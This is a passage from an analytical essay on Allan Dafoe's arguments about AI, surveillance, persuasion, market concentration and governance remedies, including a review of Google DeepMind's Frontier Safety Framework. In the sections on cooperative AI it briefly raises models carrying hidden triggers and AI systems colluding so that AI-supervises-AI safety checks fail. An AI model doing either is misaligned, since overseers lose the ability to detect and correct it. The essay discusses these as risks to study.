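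It is also unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, argued that AI does make it cheaper. Yet reported security investment in Xinjiang, the region where China has interned Uyghurs and other Muslims, rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first three months of 2017. Feldstein thought the same control would have cost far more without AI, but gave no figure for comparison. Law cites an estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. Neither total settles the question, because a government may buy many more hours of surveillance if AI makes each hour cheaper.

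Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a statistical objection in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand people flagged is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can solve this, which is too strong. At 99.99% accuracy there would be about 100 false alarms, and a second, independent check would remove most of those. False alarms also deter only a ruler who minds punishing the innocent. When Feldstein wrote, observers believed that Xinjiang's camps held a million people or more.

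The problem they describe with officials is harder to fix through engineering. During the pandemic, Chinese citizens needed a green code on their phones to move around. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The central government may want an accurate system, but the people who operate it have careers to protect.

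In Iran, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not stop millions from joining the uprising of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. The case is evidence against the view that surveillance prevents revolt. It also suggests that a ruler without autonomous weapons can sometimes find enough people willing to shoot, perhaps by bringing them in from abroad.

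Most of this evidence concerns facial recognition and specialised censorship software. General-purpose language models have learned from text written all over the world, including in free countries, so they may suffer less from the shortage of honest data. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had ChatGPT debug a social-media monitoring tool and analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. According to their promotional material, the results could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. This is evidence of attempted surveillance, but not of how well the tool worked.

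### How far chatbots change minds

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 model with volunteers and rated it 3 out of 5 for persuasion. The model is long out of date, so the rating is now a historical baseline. The tests included getting a stranger to click on a link, which is quite different from changing a political opinion.

Much larger trials have since measured political opinion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The best-performing model moved opinion by almost 12 points.

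A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. An initial shift of ten points would shrink to about four. That is a lot for a single conversation, but far from the lasting control over belief that "totalitarianism" suggests.

The trial gives little support to Dafoe's idea of persuasion tailored to the individual. Using a participant's opinions and basic facts such as age and party added less than half a point on average, though a government with years of someone's private messages might do better. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that would not deter a propagandist.

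In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI moved it 4.6 points further. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

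The AI's advantage came from supplying more arguments than a person can type, not from finding some secret weakness in its listeners. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching vanished. A government could easily supply arguments at that volume to millions of people at once.

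AI affected what people did as well as the attitudes they reported on questionnaires, which are easy to change. It raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

The people in all these experiments had agreed to take part and were free to look things up afterwards, and nobody argued the other side. A dictatorship can silence the other side permanently, which might make the effects last longer, but its citizens may distrust anything a state chatbot tells them. Trials on British volunteers can't show which matters more.

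### Who owns the models

If Dafoe's economic argument is right, a few developers should dominate AI and labour's share of income should fall. The market for language models looks like an oligopoly. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that 88% of businesses' spending on these models went to Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%). A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which here is at least 40² + 27² + 21², or 2,770. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But a leading developer can lose its position, as OpenAI did after holding about half the market in 2023.

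The labour share, meaning the share of world income that goes to workers, also fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, according to the International Labour Organization. AI is not the obvious cause, since more than a third of that fall came between 2019 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. The figures fit Dafoe's description of a long decline that AI might continue, but they are too early to show whether it has.

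Older AI abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI, whose estimates of falling training costs Dafoe cited, calculated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Persuasive ability spreads the same way. In a 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

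This is reassuring about oligopoly but less so about dictatorship, because a ruler whom one supplier turns away can try another or download a model that is a few months old. Beraja and colleagues found 7,837 facial-recognition firms in China alone, and China and the United States together account for only 28% of the export deals in the later study. If one company controlled the best surveillance software, it could keep it from a brutal government by refusing to sell.

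### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Japan's rulers, Chinese police and governments importing surveillance all adopted a technology after they felt threatened. Japan's rulers feared Perry, a foreign threat of the kind Dafoe's competition thesis requires, but the police and the importing governments feared their own citizens. That fear would still give rulers a reason to adopt such technology in a world without military rivalry.

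Detailed personal data helps the police find people, and the Chinese results suggest that this reduces protest. Using such data to tailor messages has so far made them only a little more persuasive. Dafoe treated profiling, surveillance and tailored messages as parts of one system, but on present evidence surveillance deserves more concern than tailored messages.

The economic figures and the field studies lead to different conclusions about who gains. Cheap models and competition between suppliers weaken the owners of AI, but they also make tools for repression easier to buy. Political power can therefore become more concentrated even as the AI market becomes less so.

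The persuasion trials also conflict with the research on fearful populations. Hackenburg's teams could measure changes of mind because their participants had no reason to lie about them. A dictator who ran the same experiment would not know whether the chatbot had convinced people or whether they had only learned what to answer.

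## The remedies Dafoe has proposed and the conflicts between them

Dafoe's early remedies, from the 2018 agenda, are mostly ideas for other researchers to develop. The later ones grew out of his work on cooperation and at DeepMind. Some of his remedies would make power harder to abuse, while others would concentrate it in order to keep the world safe, and Dafoe knows that these aims conflict.

### Searching data without reading it

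Dafoe suggests that cryptography could reduce the usual tradeoff between security and privacy in surveillance. He refers readers to Andrew Trask's 2017 proposal to detect crime by combining deep learning with homomorphic encryption, Ben Garfinkel's 2018 talk arguing that the future of surveillance need not be dystopian, and Awa Sun Yin's writing about OpenMined, a project for decentralised AI.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. A phone could encrypt its owner's messages before sending them anywhere. The police would run a detection program on the encrypted messages and get an encrypted score. A court holding the key would then decrypt the score and decide whether it justified a warrant to read the messages. The court must never receive the encrypted messages, because the same key would decrypt them.

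A related method, secure multiparty computation, splits up the data. Suppose three banks want to know how many suspicious transfers a customer has made in total, without revealing their own counts, which are 2, 5 and 4. Each bank breaks its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The first bank might break 2 into 6, −9 and 5, the second breaks 5 into −3, 4 and 4, and the third breaks 4 into 2, 8 and −6. Each bank then announces the sum of the three numbers it now holds. The sums are 5, 3 and 3, so the total is 11, and no bank has disclosed its own count. A fuller version could reveal only whether the total was above ten.

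Both methods limit what officials see, but officials can still choose what to look for. A program that finds plans for a bombing could find plans for a demonstration if somebody changed its training examples. The officials in Henan who reportedly turned depositors' health codes red did not need to read anyone's messages. So the cryptography protects people from nosy police overseen by an honest court, but protects them much less if the government controls the court.

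### Safeguards that depend on people

In the last part of the agenda, Dafoe asks how to design institutions that could govern advanced AI, possibly for the whole world. He worries about two opposite failures. In "totalitarian capture", a small group takes over the institution and rules through it. In a tyranny of the majority, the institution serves most people at the expense of the rest. He lists the protections countries already use: regular, free and fair elections, protected political speech, the rule of law and independent courts, divided powers, constitutional rights and federalism.

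Elections let voters remove a bad ruler, but they do little for a minority that always loses. Courts and constitutional rights can protect that minority if officials obey the judges. When a constitution divides power, a would-be dictator has to win over several institutions. In a federation, regional governments keep their own police and budgets if the central government falls.

All of this depends on people to enforce it. A court has no troops, so it relies on police officers and soldiers to carry out its orders. If a president replaced them with machines that obeyed only the president, the court could keep its independence and still be unable to enforce its orders.

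Dafoe does not claim to have solved this. He advises the field to recruit political scientists and learn from them instead of trying to "reinvent good governance". In the *Handbook*, he describes existing ways of controlling armies, companies and parties as a patchwork that periodically fails. He expects the problem of controlling powerful organisations to merge with the problem of controlling AI. The agenda also mentions protecting whistleblowers and giving AI scientists a voice in decisions. Whistleblowers would matter more as AI reduced the number of people needed for a takeover, because fewer people would be able to expose it.

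### Promising the money early

Dafoe thinks it may be easier to agree on sharing AI wealth before anyone has it. People mind distant losses less than immediate ones, an extra billion dollars means little to someone who already has hundreds of billions, and nobody yet knows who the winners will be. If ten companies have an equal chance of making one enormous fortune, a promise to give away 20% of it costs each company 2% of the fortune on average. If they wait, the winner has to give up the full 20% and will probably resist.

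Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report, with O'Keefe as first author. A company that signed this contract would commit to donating part of any profits that were extremely large compared with the world economy. In the report's illustrative schedule, it would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

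If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. A company with $20 trillion in profit would pay about $6.8 trillion. Because the rates on lower profits are low, making the promise today costs a company little.

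The second company would still keep about $13 trillion, far more than the United States government spends in a year. The clause shares out income but does not change who controls the technology, so it addresses poverty and inequality better than it addresses political power. Somebody would also have to enforce it against a company that might by then be richer than any state. This is a reason for companies to sign early, though signing early does not guarantee that they will pay.

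### From a standards office to a world monopoly

The agenda describes four kinds of international body meant to prevent an AI race between states. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. Dafoe considered this feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". A stronger body, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators. A third would have enough power to enforce the rules itself.

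The strongest design would give control of AI to one agency, which would develop the most powerful systems under a global monopoly, sufficiently outside the control of the great powers. Dafoe names this design after the Atomic Development Authority, a body that American planners proposed unsuccessfully in 1946 to control dangerous nuclear materials.

Dafoe lists conditions that make agreements more likely, including a strong shared interest, trust, clear terms and easy verification. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on clarity and verification, and on how much a state would risk or gain if somebody cheated. It might do better on shared interest if governments came to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk. In 2018, he also thought China and the West had a more cooperative relationship than rivals in earlier arms races, but American restrictions since then on selling advanced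 chips to China make agreement harder.

### When safety needs a stronger ruler

The central conflict among the remedies is over *stabilization*, Dafoe's term for preventing anyone from developing or using world-destroying technology. In the agenda, he writes that this might require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down quickly. He writes that a cooperating world with several centres of power might be enough, but that safety "may require concentration of power and authority". He describes security and autonomy as crucial principles in tension, and asks which arrangements would infringe least on people's freedom.

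This proposal is in tension with the warning about robust totalitarianism. A dictator would have an obvious reason to seize an agency that could inspect every AI project, close any of them and run the only advanced systems. Its founders might be trustworthy, but the successors they chose might not be. Foreign enemies have helped to end several totalitarian regimes, but a world monopoly, unlike a national government, would have no foreign rivals.

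Dafoe's defence is that the alternative could be worse. In the *Handbook*, he argues that building strong global institutions would be a challenge without historical precedent, but that they may be needed to avoid the greatest dangers of great-power competition. Many people would choose the agency if it carried a small chance of tyranny and the alternative was a large chance of a war that killed most people. But nobody knows either probability, and a government that wanted emergency powers would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of war.

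AI projects can be inspected without watching citizens. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than individual people, and cryptographic checks might let inspectors confirm some facts about a system without learning its owner's secrets. But training costs keep falling, so if inspectors still considered today's leading models dangerous several years from now, they would have to watch universities and small businesses as well as a few giant sites. An arrangement that began with light surveillance could become far more intrusive even if its purpose stayed the same.

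### Better bargains, and the people left out

*Cooperative AI* offers a way to reduce conflict without a central ruler. Dafoe distinguishes cooperative skill from a cooperative temperament. Someone negotiating through an AI system wants it to represent them loyally, so a system that gives everything away would serve them badly. The skill is finding a deal that leaves both sides better off, and it includes understanding the other side, communicating with it and making credible promises.

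In one of his examples, two people put their AI representatives in a sealed box. The representatives can discuss everything their owners want to hide, but the only thing that comes out is a proposed deal or a message that there is no deal, so the owners would have less reason to bluff or withhold information. Dafoe also cites the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that summarises people's views on a policy and drafts a statement of common ground. Its researchers reported that it did this better than the human mediators they employed.

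Wiblin doubted that this needed special research, since any useful AI agent will have to cooperate. Dafoe agreed that some skill at cooperating would come anyway, but he wanted it to arrive earlier, as one might want seatbelts before faster cars. He also doubted that very capable systems would automatically cooperate well. Their goals may be stranger than human goals, and a system could contain a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour, which inspecting its internals might not reveal.

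A harder problem is that cooperation benefits the people who take part but may harm everyone else, as when criminals work together or companies fix prices. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he regards cooperative skill as dual-use, able to serve good or bad ends. He still thinks raising everyone's skill is probably beneficial, because he expects the shared gains to outweigh the antisocial harms. He compares it to trade, where a new partner may take business from an old one, but in the long run almost everybody finds a useful role in the world economy.

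The comparison works only for people who have something to offer. Wiblin pointed to farm animals, which cannot bargain and have suffered enormously as humans got better at cooperating. Dafoe accepted the example and said it might be a warning for humans, because AI systems could one day leave them out in the same way. He considers collusion between AI systems one of the largest drawbacks of the research, because many safety methods rely on one system to supervise another. He proposes studying the danger first and continuing to test whether the research does more good than harm.

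Citizens who want to overthrow a dictator need to coordinate, but so do the generals and police chiefs who keep the dictator in power. Better cooperation would help both groups, but the generals can usually talk to each other more safely. Dafoe's argument from shared gains is about the world as a whole and doesn't cover who would benefit inside a dictatorship.

Wiblin also noted that many proposals depend on people being able to promise that they won't use future power to oppress others, which humanity has never been able to guarantee. Dafoe said nobody should count on AI to solve this, but he found one idea from the researcher Carl Shulman compelling. Two rivals' AI systems would jointly build a third, check that it had no hidden loyalty to either side, and hand decisions over to it. The arrangement could end a dangerous rivalry if the check worked, but it would also create another central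 authority.

### Releasing models or keeping them back

Dafoe's main safeguard in case tests miss a dangerous ability is staged release. Google first uses a model internally, then gives it to a growing number of trusted testers, and then offers it more widely. Even after the public gets access, Google can keep the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it can add safeguards or change the model if a problem appears. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

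Publishing the weights removes that option. Dafoe grants that open-weight models are useful to scientists and developers, who can study and adapt them freely. But once people have saved copies, the company can't take the model back, and anyone who wants to misuse it has it too. A company that has doubts can wait and publish later.

In reply to this kind of worry, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta published the weights of its Llama models, has argued that good actors have far more resources than bad ones. Dafoe answers that whether this is enough depends on the cost of defence. Suppose defenders have $100 for every dollar an attacker has. They are safe if each dollar of attack takes a dollar to prevent or repair, but if it takes $1,000, they have a tenth of what they need. He thinks biological weapons are closer to the second case, because a vaccine takes time to distribute and many people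 would fall ill first. Software is often easier to patch.

Both arguments change when the attacker is a government. A state usually has more money than its dissidents, so Zuckerberg's reasoning fails in a dictatorship. But withholding weights does little to stop such a state either, because it can build its own systems or use older models that are already public. Open weights also give citizens tools that neither a company nor a censor can switch off remotely. The case for withholding weights is therefore weaker as a defense against authoritarian rule than as a defense against biological weapons.

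Secrecy also leaves the best models with a few firms. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that in a good outcome, responsible developers control the best models and use them to defend against people misusing weaker ones. Wiblin replied that this always requires a kind of hegemon, though he could not think of an alternative. During a staged release, the company decides which businesses and governments get the strongest tools first.

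Open weights would not fully solve that. A paper Dafoe co-wrote on "democratising AI", listed in GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, distinguishes four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider share of profits and wider control over decisions. Publishing weights helps with use and development, but it doesn't give the public a say in what the company builds next.

### Companies as their own examiners

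*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google's procedure for detecting dangerous abilities and responding to them. Wiblin objected that a company deciding whether its own product is too dangerous to sell has an obvious conflict of interest. Dafoe answered that governments, outside testers and nonprofits should all have a role, and that company frameworks are a first guess at what future rules might contain. He hoped for a common standard instead of a separate framework at every company.

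Wiblin objected that AI companies say they want binding rules but have yet to lobby for a specific law that would really restrict them. Dafoe pointed to commitments Google had made at the White House and at international summits, and said its staff had worked hard to honour them. He also mentioned the European Union's AI Act, whose code of practice was then under negotiation. The European law is the strongest part of this answer, because a company can revise a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive.

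Google DeepMind released the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, in April 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. For each kind of misuse, it sets a critical capability level, the point at which a model without extra safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm.

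Google's manipulation threshold covers persuasion. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Relying on society's defences is reasonable in a country with a free press, but a dictatorship removes many of them.

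Google has applied the test. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives manipulation about fifteen pages, more than it gives either cyberattacks or weapons, and includes independent external testing. The external tests are a partial answer to Wiblin, though Google still makes the final decision.

The framework has no separate threshold for a government that uses a model to watch or repress its own citizens. It is poorly suited to ordinary surveillance, because a model can sort millions of messages without any extreme ability. A model could therefore pass every test in the framework and still be very useful to a secret police force. Google has other policies on responsible use, so the lack of a threshold doesn't mean that the company allows such use.

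The framework also sets no threshold for insiders who try to seize power. Google DeepMind says it monitors the risk of misuse by insiders, but considers baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Those controls could stop a rogue engineer, but they offer less protection against an executive who passes the background check and decides who gets access. The framework does recommend stronger security once models substantially accelerate AI research, possibly including measures that prevent anyone from gaining access alone.

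Responsibility for the decisions is also unclear from outside. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section on governance that names no person or committee. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called that section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement. In August 2026, Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news article, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public-policy division. The move could give them some distance from the people building the models, but would put them alongside the people who deal with governments for Google.

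There is still no common standard of the kind Dafoe wanted. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with their own policies. When Google decides whether a risky model is acceptable to release, its framework allows it to consider whether competitors already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. That is sensible for one company, but if every developer reasons the same way and there is no common standard, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Dafoe warned about this kind of competitive pressure in 2018.
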